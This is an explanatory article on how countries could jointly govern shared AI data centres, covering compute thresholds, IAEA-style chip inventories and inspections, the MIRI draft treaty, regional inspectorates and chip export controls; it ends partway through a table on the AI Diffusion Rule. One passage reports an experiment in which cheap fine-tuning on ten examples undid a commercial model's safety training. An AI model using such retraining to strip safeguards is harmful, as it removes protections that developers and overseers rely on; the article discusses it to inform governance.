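# How countries could jointly govern shared AI computing infrastructure and the models trained on it

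## What a cross-border AI project is and what has to be agreed

A cross-border AI project is an AI data centre that falls under more than one government. Its chips come from one country, its building stands in a second, and its investors, customers and AI models may belong to several more. Some projects are commercial, as when an American cloud company rents out machines in Singapore. Others are ventures between governments, such as the AI gigafactories, very large data centres that the European Union supports under its supercomputing programme. "Compute" means both the computing power used to train and run AI models and the hardware that supplies it. Sharing compute is hard because each government controls only part of the project.

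### The layers of a project

A project starts with AI chips, which are processors built or mainly used for AI work. American companies design most of them, chiefly Nvidia, followed by Google, Amazon and AMD. The supply chain narrows sharply after design, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by the research group Epoch AI, with one company in Taiwan, TSMC, manufacturing nearly all of the world's AI chips. TSMC needs fast memory, mostly from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States, and extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. A government with one of these companies on its soil can require a licence before the goods leave, and the United States and several allies do so to restrict sales to China. Governments have less control once the goods are delivered. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI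 Compute*, points out that export controls depend on someone being able to check who ends up using the chips, but provide no way to do so.

The project also needs a building and electricity. The host state, the country where the data centre stands, has the strongest bargaining position on both because it grants the planning permission and the grid connection, and its police and courts can reach the machines. Electricity matters as much as land. One chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, and a site typically needs about twice what its chips draw, so 100,000 chips need roughly 200 megawatts. *Shared infrastructure can enable sovereign AI* (Li and Mueller, 2026) cites waits of eight to ten years for a grid connection in the United Kingdom.

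Few countries can host AI computing infrastructure on a significant scale. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) surveyed what six large American and Chinese cloud companies offered in October 2023. It found data centre regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had regions with AI chips for rent. The count leaves out private data centres and Google's own chips, and it is three years old, but newer figures are just as lopsided. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. Location also matters legally. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that a state can write laws about machines abroad but will struggle to enforce them, and that the state where the machines are located may object.

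A cloud service is the company that runs a data center's machines and rents them to users. It opens and closes accounts, decides when each customer's jobs run, and can cut off a customer within hours from another continent. Its home government can order it to do so. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Even the best-known AI developers mostly rent. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud partners own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Renting also allows remote access, which means using chips in another country over the internet without importing any.

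The project produces a trained model, which is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it. At first the developer has it, so the developer's home government has the most control. The host state also has some control, because the file is stored on discs inside its borders.

Users come last, and their governments control the right to sell to them. The European Union relies on this control more than anyone. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A developer that wants European customers is subject to those powers even if it has no chips, buildings or staff in Europe.

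### How to count computing power

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its weights as it processes a huge amount of data, which keeps thousands of linked chips busy for weeks. Running a model, also called inference, means using the finished weights to answer a request. Each answer takes little computing, and requests can go to whichever site has spare capacity, but a popular model keeps chips busy around the clock, all year.

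The unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. A training run's size is the total number of FLOP it uses, and a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can do each second. Because chips differ so much in speed, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's top speed by that of the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and multiplies by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

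A small calculation shows what the numbers mean. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives the H100's marketed performance as about 15,800, in a unit that multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each figure the chip handles. For 16-bit arithmetic, divide by 16: the chip does about 990 trillion operations a second, or near enough 10^15. The EU's AI Act, the Union's main law on the subject, draws a line at 10^25 FLOP. The time a training run takes to reach that line is

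time = 10^25 ÷ (number of chips × 10^15 × share of top speed achieved).

A single H100 at top speed would need 10^10 seconds, about 317 years, to reach the European threshold. A site with 10,000 H100s, which is small by current standards, would need eleven and a half days. Chips do not hold their top speed through a whole training run, and if they averaged 40% of it, the site would need 29 days. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. At top speed, that stock could in principle reach the threshold in about eleven minutes.

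H100-equivalents are a rough measure because they are based on speeds from specification sheets. They are least useful for running models, which depends heavily on memory and the links between chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced a separate index that accounts for both. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this index, capacity for running AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks step by step) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Partners who divide a data centre by H100-equivalents could therefore split its computing capacity fairly but still get unfair shares of useful service.

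A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or limit applies. European Union law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The United States also tied reporting duties to compute thresholds under an executive order from October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

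Compute thresholds are easy to state but quickly become outdated. By the figure Ansari cites, the compute behind the largest models has doubled about every six months, a sixteenfold rise in two years. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. Partners who write a FLOP threshold into a contract should therefore set a date for revising it. They should also ask where the compute figure for each model will come from, because Ansari found that regulators in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have relied on developers' self-reporting.

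### What the partners must settle

Suppose four governments pool money for a site with 10,000 H100s in one of their countries, and an American company runs it. The governments need answers to at least six questions before construction starts.

- Who pays, and how often? Epoch AI found that leading chips drop out of frontier training quickly: the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. The partners will face a second bill for chips while the building is still fairly new, and one of them may have lost interest by then.
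- Who gets computing time? A partner with a tenth of the shares could have 1,000 chips all year or all 10,000 for five weeks. On paper the two are equal. In practice the 29-day training run fits into the five weeks, and on 1,000 chips it would take about 290 days.
- Who may be refused? The United States may attach conditions to the chip licence that bar certain users, and the partners may have lists of their own. Somebody has to look into each new customer's owners and purposes, and a customer turned away here can split its work among other providers.
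- Whose law governs the data and the models? Li and Mueller advise partners to name the jurisdiction and the method of settling disputes, and to say what follows if their laws diverge or a government invokes emergency powers.
- Who checks? The operator already records chip-hours, power draw and network traffic for its bills, which makes it the cheapest source of evidence. It is also a party with an interest in the result. Outside auditors would need access to the records and probably to the building.
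- What happens if a partner leaves? The building stays where it is. A departing partner may want its money back, its data deleted, and a copy of any model that the partners trained together.

The host state has the strongest position in most of these disputes because only it can physically shut the others out of the computing site. The other parties therefore have reason to settle the terms before they pay.

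### Governing the hardware and governing the models

An agreement about the machines only partly settles the last item on that list, because once a partner has copied a jointly trained model, the copy cannot be taken back. Chips suit regulation for three reasons that Ansari takes from earlier work: large clusters use so much electricity that outsiders can detect them, sellers can withhold chips from a particular buyer, and FLOP can be counted. A file of weights has none of these advantages, and it can be copied across a border in minutes while the original stays in place.

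Some developers publish their models' weights on purpose. Anyone can then download such a model, run it without the developer's knowledge and retrain it, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which retraining on ten specially written examples, for under 20 cents, undid a commercial model's safety training. A job that small would fall below any compute threshold. Gomes concludes that control should move to the hardware, with safeguards built into the chips. That approach suits a large shared data centre well enough, but Gomes also reports that free tools already let people run compressed models on consumer computers, which an agreement about data centres will not cover.

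Partners therefore need a separate set of terms for the models, covering who may hold the weights and how securely, whether anyone may publish them, and who is responsible for a version that somebody has altered. A country may also be stricter about one than the other. It might welcome a foreign data centre but restrict the models trained in it, or refuse the data centre but let its citizens use the models freely.

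### Where the proposals came from

Most current proposals date back to 2023 and were first concerned with dangerous models, with shared facilities added later. In May of that year, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful systems, referring to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The proposed authority would cover any project above a threshold of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits and restrict releases, and tracking compute and energy use would help it find the projects it covered. Companies would adopt the rules voluntarily at first, and individual countries would follow. Projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General,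 soon backed the idea, according to *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

Scholars then set about sorting the possibilities. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described four kinds of institution, each with a precedent:

- a commission to establish the state of scientific knowledge, like the UN's climate panel
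- a governance organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, like the bodies for civil aviation and nuclear energy
- a collaborative to spread access to advanced AI, like the vaccine alliance Gavi
- a joint safety research project, like the physics laboratory CERN

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals and identifies seven institutional models: building scientific consensus, building political consensus and norms, coordinating regulation, enforcing standards or restrictions, responding to emergencies, conducting joint research, and distributing benefits or access. It also warns that governments have recently preferred extending existing institutions to founding new ones.

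No global inspectorate has been set up. The 2024 paper on a "regime complex" predicted several overlapping bodies rather than one, and so far that looks like the better forecast. Some countries still want a central body, though. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported in October that Finland and Norway had called for an international organisation to monitor AI safety, that 20 more countries had signed the call, and that the EU was backing it. The United States opposes such international regulation.

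### Five proposals and four disputes

Current proposals for shared computing infrastructure fall into five groups. An inspection agency modelled on the IAEA would send outside inspectors to large data centres. Chip-exporting countries could coordinate their export controls through supplier agreements that attach the same conditions to every sale. Governments could own data centres jointly or buy computing power as a group. A host state could sign an agreement that lets another state's law govern the data in all or part of a data centre, an arrangement known as a digital embassy. International organisations or regional pools could provide computing time to countries that have little of their own.

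Supporters of these proposals disagree on four questions. The first is whether inspectors can verify what a data centre is computing without learning its owner's secrets. The second is whether controlling chips will still be a way to control AI as developers learn to do more with less hardware. The third, which lawyers dispute, is whose rules apply when the chips, the building, the developer and the users fall under different governments. The fourth is whether governments, especially those of the United States and China, would join an international authority and obey it when it ruled against them.

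## An inspection agency on the model of the IAEA

Most of the IAEA's work is closer to auditing than to the hunt for secret data centres that the phrase "an IAEA for AI" suggests. Under its system of checks, called safeguards, operators and governments keep accounts of nuclear material and inspectors test them. The agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Whether the method suits a shared data centre depends on how much inspectors can learn about chips from similar accounts.

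### How nuclear safeguards work

A state first declares its nuclear material and the plants that handle it. It must give the IAEA the design of a new plant as soon as its authorities decide to build one. Inspectors visit during construction to compare the plant with its design, and they return after maintenance to check for changes that would allow unreported work.

Once the plant is running, the operator records all material that enters and leaves, and periodically measures what is there. Opening stock plus receipts minus shipments gives the amount that should be present, and the IAEA calls any difference between this and the measured amount "material unaccounted for". Inspectors compare the operator's records with the state's reports and take their own measurements.

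The IAEA uses seals and cameras to monitor sites in the weeks between inspectors' visits. If the seal on a store is intact, inspectors know that nobody has opened it and don't have to measure the contents again. In 2014, the agency applied more than 23,000 seals and carried out more than 2,700 inspections and design checks (IAEA 2015).

Most inspections are routine, and some of these happen at short notice. During routine inspections, inspectors visit only the points in a plant through which material should flow. If the state's information and explanations are not enough for the agency to do its job, the agency may carry out a special inspection.

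The IAEA judges losses of nuclear material against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. IAEA training slides give the technical aim as "timely detection of diversion" and say that the risk of early discovery deters diversion. For plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is nearly ready for use in a weapon, the agency aims to notice a loss within about a month.

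All of this concerns material that the state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside its safeguarded plants. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that states may sign. Under it, a state gives the agency information about its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste sites, and about related research and exports. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already inspecting the site. They can also take environmental samples elsewhere.

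The extra access lets the agency draw broader conclusions. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* reports that, as of the end of 2019, the IAEA had concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 69 of the 131 countries with both a full safeguards agreement and the protocol. The agency was still evaluating the other 62. For 44 countries without the protocol, it could vouch only for the material they had declared.

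### Counting chips

A data centre could keep the same kind of accounts. Suppose a shared site held 40,000 AI chips at the last count, and has since received 10,000 and retired 1,500. It should now have 48,500. If inspectors count 48,300, then 200 chips are unaccounted for.

Expected: 40,000 + 10,000 − 1,500 = 48,500

Unexplained: 48,500 − 48,300 = 200

Chips are easier to count than plutonium. In a reprocessing plant, some of the plutonium is dissolved in acid or stuck in the pipes, so the operator has to estimate how much is there. For a plant that handles 8 tonnes a year, a measurement error of 1% is 80 kg, ten times what the IAEA calls a significant quantity. Chips can be counted exactly and can carry serial numbers, so inspectors could identify each missing chip.

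Inspectors could not tell from the count why chips were missing. A technician may have thrown out failed chips without recording it, a delivery may have arrived short, or somebody may have sold the chips. Inspectors would have to go through repair logs and delivery notes to find out.

Accounts that balance can also be false. An operator could record working chips as retired and move them elsewhere, or leave a delivery out of the books. The accounts would still balance, and inspectors would discover the missing delivery only by comparing them with the seller's records. The IAEA collects reports on imports and exports of nuclear material for much the same reason. An undeclared data centre would not appear in the accounts, and the Additional Protocol addresses this problem for nuclear plants.

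The biggest gap is that an operator can misuse a chip without removing it. An operator could train a forbidden model over a weekend, and inspectors arriving on Monday would find every chip in its rack with its seal intact. Catching this requires technical checks on what the chips are computing. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political prospects of an agreement can depend on such checks.

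### Belfield's International AI Agency

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) makes one detailed proposal for such a body, the International AI Agency. Like the IAEA, it would set safeguards standards, monitor compliance, and help countries gain access to the technology. Access matters to the bargain because the IAEA's founding statute charges it with spreading the benefits of atomic energy as well as guarding against military use.

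The scheme starts with national law, under which each member's regulator would require developers to give notice before the largest training runs. Belfield proposes a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which no training run had passed at the time, and expects the threshold to rise. Developers would also have to report how they protect their model weights, declare large data centres and share safety test results. The agency would align these national regimes with one another and certify them. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips.

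Belfield wants the agency to certify governments and also to monitor companies and inspect data centres. A rival plan from 2023 would have an international body certify only jurisdictions, much as the UN's civil aviation agency audits national authorities and leaves them to oversee the airlines. Belfield treats the difference as one of degree, but it is important for a cross-border project because a certificate would go to the host state, which may have a weak regulator or own part of the site. The other partners would learn more from an agency that could examine the site itself.

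Belfield proposes introducing inspections last. Government institutes would first test models together and share their methods, then governments would agree on standards at AI summits, and the agency would begin with published documents and remote monitoring. The IAEA also took time to develop its inspections. It was founded in 1957 but had no model agreement on them until the early 1970s. AI inspectors would visit only the largest clusters and might check a random selection of chips or racks for signs of tampering. Belfield limits the visits to protect trade secrets, a concern that led the American drug industry to lobby in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention.

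Belfield thought the agency would most likely consist of the United States and its allies, without China. That would make the agency easier to set up, but its inspectors would be checking the countries its members worry about least.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The second detailed plan puts the United States and China at the centre. In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a full draft treaty with commentary. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task until researchers know how to do it safely. They think that could take decades. Inspection in their plan therefore serves a ban, with these limits:

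| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The ban begins at a tenth of the training compute at which European law presumes systemic risk. The researchers count between 50 and 100 models that had passed the ban's threshold by mid-2025. They set it low because developers keep finding more efficient methods. By an estimate they cite, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year.

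A developer who wanted to train in the middle band would hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run in writing.

The chip rules would apply to any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find all such clusters, gather them in declared and monitored facilities, and submit a register with locations, types, quantities and serial numbers. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until the agreement's technical body certified its destruction, which deals with the false write-offs described above. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into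 a larger facility and use it remotely.

The commentary explains why the line is at 16. Sixteen H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half of top speed. From those figures one can work out a significant quantity for chips:

16 chips × 730 days ≈ 11,700 chip-days to reach the ban

The 200 missing chips could reach the banned threshold in 58 days, well before the next 90-day update of the register. A loss of about 130 chips is enough to reach it between 90-day counts (11,700 chip-days ÷ 90 days), compared with 390 if the counts are monthly. The chips still in the building are more worrying, because 48,300 of them working together could in principle reach the threshold in under six hours. A register cannot detect that, so the draft also requires continuous on-site monitoring.

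The significant quantity for plutonium has stayed at 8 kg for decades, but the equivalent for chips would shrink. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, then in two years about 14 chips could do what takes 130 today. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research into better training methods, which they concede is controversial and would normally be a bad idea.

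Inspectors may also struggle to find the chips. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably locate one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The 16-chip rule therefore covers many clusters that foreign inspectors could not find on their own. Enforcing it would depend on sales records, whistleblowers and the police of the country where the chips are located, which may be the country under suspicion.

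Cost looks like a smaller obstacle. The IAEA's safeguards budget for 2014, including voluntary contributions, was about €163 million. At the 2025 price above, 10,000 H100s for a single site would have cost over $300 million. Monitoring data centres continuously would take more staff than periodic nuclear inspections do, but it would still cost much less than the hardware.

Adopting the whole draft would defeat the purpose of many shared projects. An EU gigafactory could still run existing models and train small ones, but it could not train the large European models its backers want. The researchers themselves say that the political will for the agreement does not exist. The register, the notice of transfers and the certified destruction of old chips are more useful than the ban, because partners could adopt them at whatever compute threshold they liked, or with none.

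### Which of the IAEA's tools carry over

Belfield and the MIRI researchers borrow the design of the nuclear system. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the system's tools one at a time, without arguing for or against an agency. It covers 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme. Krawec grouped them by whether the information comes from the state, the agency's own fieldwork, or other sources such as news reports and satellite pictures. For each tool, Krawec looked for an equivalent in model development and in compute, then judged how hard it would be to build, whether one party could implement it alone, who would want it and how soon it could start. The ratings are Krawec's own judgement, and nobody has tried the tools on a data centre.

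The IAEA's database of public information is the practice that would transfer best to AI. Its software searches the web for news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts about nuclear activity, adds new items twice a day, and tags them by country and facility for analysts to confirm or discard. Krawec rates an AI version as highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Krawec gives a medium rating to voluntary reporting, in which states tell the IAEA more than they are required to. AI developers already publish documents describing their models' abilities and risks, and they could add compute use or incident reports, but only if they chose to.

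Inventory lists, confidential reports in which an operator would itemise its chips, servers, memory and network equipment, get a low rating. No existing international authority could demand such a report. Many other IAEA tools depend on measuring nuclear material and have no obvious counterpart in AI. For instance, a swab of dust can show that enriched uranium passed through a room, but the traces of a training run are mainly in the operator's own records.

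These ratings reflect how easily somebody could start using each tool, not how much it would reveal. A public database might well show a new site with 100,000 chips, but it would never show that 200 had gone missing from an old one. The inventory list would show that loss, yet it has the lowest rating. Krawec's reason for the low rating largely does not apply to a shared data centre, because the partners can write the duty to report into the founding contract and name an auditor before they pay for anything, without waiting for a world authority.

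### Regional inspectorates

Nuclear inspection also has regional versions, which are a closer model for shared data centres than a world agency is. One belongs to Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which six countries founded by treaty in 1957. The European Commission employs its inspectors. Plant operators report directly to the Commission rather than through their governments, and the treaty gives inspectors access at all times to the places, records and people that deal with civilian nuclear material. If an operator refuses, the Commission can seek an order from the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission's penalties range from a warning to taking the material away. The system also covers civilian material in France, although France has nuclear weapons.

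The IAEA works alongside Euratom's inspectors rather than replacing them. Under an agreement signed in 1973, it checks Euratom's work and draws its own conclusions. Since the 1990s, the two bodies have shared equipment and carried out many inspections together. In a policy document, the IAEA (2014) also commits to consulting "the State and/or regional authority" on how it applies safeguards.

Argentina and Brazil have a different arrangement, in which each country's inspectors visit the other's nuclear plants. Both had enriched uranium outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and each had reason to wonder about the other's intentions. In 1991 they set up a joint agency, ABACC, with headquarters in Rio de Janeiro, to run the inspections. A four-party agreement brought in the IAEA, which works alongside ABACC but reaches its own conclusions.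 Both countries joined the treaty only after they had set up this regional system.

ABACC's history also includes a dispute over industrial secrets. Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind screens to protect their design. In 2004 it agreed with the IAEA on a way for inspectors to check the plant without fully seeing the machines. A data center operator that did not want rivals to study its server racks could ask for similar terms.

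Euratom is the obvious precedent for inspecting the EU's gigafactories. A European inspectorate could keep one register of the chips at all the sites, with the power to enter them and compare the operators' records with the suppliers'. If a global agency were ever created, it could check the inspectorate's work, as the IAEA checks Euratom's. The Commission already has powers over AI models sold in Europe, but it also helps to fund the gigafactories, so it would be inspecting projects it wants to succeed. For that reason, outside auditors would be worth having even without a global agency to send them.

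Euratom's powers depend on a common court, which most groups of countries do not have. Partners in a shared project in the Gulf or Southeast Asia could more easily copy ABACC and let each partner's inspectors check the others' sites. The MIRI draft similarly pairs American and Chinese inspectors. Mutual inspection works best when every partner has something to inspect, but in a project with a single site, only the host would be inspected. The partners could make inspection mutual by opening their own national data centres to the same inspectors.

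A regional system also has to keep working when a member leaves. When the United Kingdom left Euratom along with the EU, it had to build a national safeguards system to replace Euratom's. If a country that hosts a data centre left a regional AI inspectorate, the remaining members would have an out-of-date register and no right to enter the site.

### Is AI too unlike uranium?

Critics have attacked the nuclear comparison since 2023. Belfield groups their objections into three: governments do not agree on the danger, AI is software, not a physical substance, and the IAEA has failed.

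Belfield's 2024 answer on the danger was that the leading states already saw advanced AI as a possible threat to national security, and that testing would show how serious it was. Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian-Lebanese diplomat and one of eight candidates for UN Secretary-General, went further in September 2026. In an interview carried in Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), she called for governments to regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons and said that the United States and China had to agree on the technology's future. She did not propose an inspectorate. António Guterres, the current Secretary-General, came closer in November, when he asked the Security Council for common methods to verify risks and for "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for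 AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported his one-year deadline for the framework. Speeches at the UN do not amount to agreement between the United States and China, though.

The most serious objection is that AI is software. Belfield accepts that a trained model is intangible but replies that training one requires physical infrastructure. According to the paper's forecast, the largest training run of 2030 could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. The supply chain for AI chips is also narrower than the nuclear one. Many steps in making the chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each item on the international list of dual-use nuclear goods has between 6 and 59. Belfield compares training to uranium enrichment because both use rare, conspicuous machines to turn a widely available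 input into something dangerous.

That reply works as long as training runs stay very large. Belfield acknowledges that the case weakens if developers find much more efficient methods or learn to spread training over many sites. The comparison with enrichment also fails for the finished product. Inspectors can sample the gas in an enrichment plant to measure whether it is reactor fuel or bomb material, but they have no comparable test for a file of model weights and cannot control its copies.

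Critics can point to the IAEA's failures in Iran, Syria and North Korea, while Belfield replies that most assessments rate the agency a remarkable success. Which view is right depends partly on how many failures one can tolerate. Scher and colleagues note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states down, even though India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it and North Korea did so after leaving. A single such case would defeat the purpose of their own agreement, because they believe that one superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone. The partners in a shared data centre have less at stake in most disputes, such as whether one of them has taken more than its share or let in a customer it had promised to refuse. For these disputes, an inspectorate that catches most violations would be well worth its cost.

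## Export controls and agreements among chip suppliers

Inspectors need the host's consent to enter a data centre. A government that controls the supply of chips can make that consent a condition of sale, without a treaty or a new agency. The United States has gone furthest with this approach, through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that grants export licences.

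### How a licence shapes a foreign data centre

Export controls apply to a list of goods. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sets out the American entry for AI chips, which covers any chip with a "total processing performance" of at least 4,800, along with some slower chips that have a lot of computing power for their area. An H100 scores 15,824 (989 trillion operations a second × 16 bits), more than three times the threshold. The list also includes servers that contain such chips. American law also covers foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so a sale from Taiwan to Malaysia can need the American government's permission.

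The buyer's ownership matters as well as its location. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* gives the example of a Chinese cloud company with a data centre in a country that faces no restrictions. The duty applies when the seller has "knowledge" of where the chips are going. In American export law, that includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a seller can't avoid the duty by choosing not to ask.

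Export controls continue to apply after delivery. Sending the chips on to another country (a re-export) or handing them to a new owner in the same country (a transfer) may need its own licence. Partners who plan to pay for new chips by selling their old ones should therefore check who will be allowed to buy the old ones.

Licences also carry conditions. In January 2026 BIS began to review sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the conditions include proof of sufficient supply in the United States, third-party testing there, and safeguards on customers and remote access. A shared data centre that accepted similar conditions would have to decide who could use it partly by American rules.

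Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, and civil fines can reach twice the value of the sale. American courts may struggle to reach a foreign operator, but BIS can put the operator on its Entity List, which cuts it off from listed American goods unless it gets a licence. This could hurt a data centre more than a fine would, because it needs spare parts and a new generation of chips every few years.

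### Why suppliers might do without a treaty

One attraction of export controls is speed. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, count seven years from the first American proposal for international control of nuclear material to the speech by President Eisenhower that started serious talks. Governments then took three years to negotiate the IAEA's statute and another year to bring it into force. By contrast, BIS filed its latest chip rule on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later.

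Buyers also have a reason to comply, because they will want more chips. Belfield points out that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because a company that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying new generations, and that each order gives the supplier a chance to check whether the buyer kept its last promises. Only a few governments would have to take part. According to Belfield, companies from the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the supply chain.

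A government that can make a rule in three days can change it just as quickly, which is a risk for partners financing a building that will last for decades. The supplier may also be protecting its own industry. Bernabei and colleagues quote France's AI Commission, which said that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI would reinforce "American dominance by slowing the development of foreign AI capabilities". The American conditions so far mostly address theft, smuggling and Chinese use. A supplier could also require buyers to test their models for dangerous abilities, but buyers would be more likely to accept that from a group of governments than from their main competitor.

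### Three earlier clubs of suppliers

Governments have coordinated their export controls since the start of the Cold War, when the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began keeping Western technology from the Soviet bloc. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a looser system for arms and dual-use goods, replaced CoCom. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear trade.

| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
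|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1949–1994 | Since 1996 | Since the mid-1970s |
| Members | 17 at the end: NATO without Iceland, plus Japan and Australia | 42, including Russia but not China or Taiwan | 48, including the United States, Russia and China |
| Decisions | Unanimity; one member could veto another's sale of a listed item | Consensus on the lists; each member decides on its own sales | Consensus on the guidelines; each member decides on its own sales |
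| Enforcement | National law | National law; members report some sales and refusals | National law; the IAEA inspects many of the buyers |

None of the three could itself punish a company. In the 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke CoCom's rules by selling the Soviet Union machine tools and controllers that could make quieter submarine propellers. Japan and Norway took action, and the US Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years. CoCom's controls were strict because the members had a common enemy and the largest of them was willing to punish the others' companies.

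The Wassenaar Arrangement adds an item to its control lists only when all 42 members agree, usually at a yearly meeting after months of technical talks. Each government then has to change its own law. Russia, one of the countries the other members most want to restrict, can block any proposal. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, several members have adopted controls without waiting for the whole group to agree. In 2024, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada each put similar controls on quantum computers and some advanced chip technology into national law. Even if Wassenaar moved faster, it would be poorly suited to controlling AI chips because Taiwan, which makes nearly all of them, is not a member.

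The Nuclear Suppliers Group comes closest to what supporters of chip conditions want. Its guidelines allow members to sell reactors and fuel to countries without nuclear weapons only if the buyer accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. Sellers can rely on the IAEA to check compliance, but chip suppliers have to investigate their customers themselves. In 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the group's members agreed by consensus to exempt India from the safeguards requirement, although India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

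Under a veto like CoCom's, one supplier government could block the whole chip order for a shared data centre by objecting to a single partner. If one government refused an export under Wassenaar, the project could apply to another, although there are almost no other suppliers of AI chips. Under the nuclear model, the partners would know in advance what conditions they had to meet, provided that an inspectorate existed to certify that they had met them.

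### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. BIS never enforced the rule, but no government has published a more detailed plan for who may have how many chips.

It sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 partners could buy chips with few restrictions. Macau and the countries under arms embargo remained cut off. Every other country fell into a middle group, where buyers could place small orders, apply for a licence within a cap for their country, or qualify as trusted operators. In H100s, at 15,824 points each, the limits for the middle group come to:

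| Limit | Points | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
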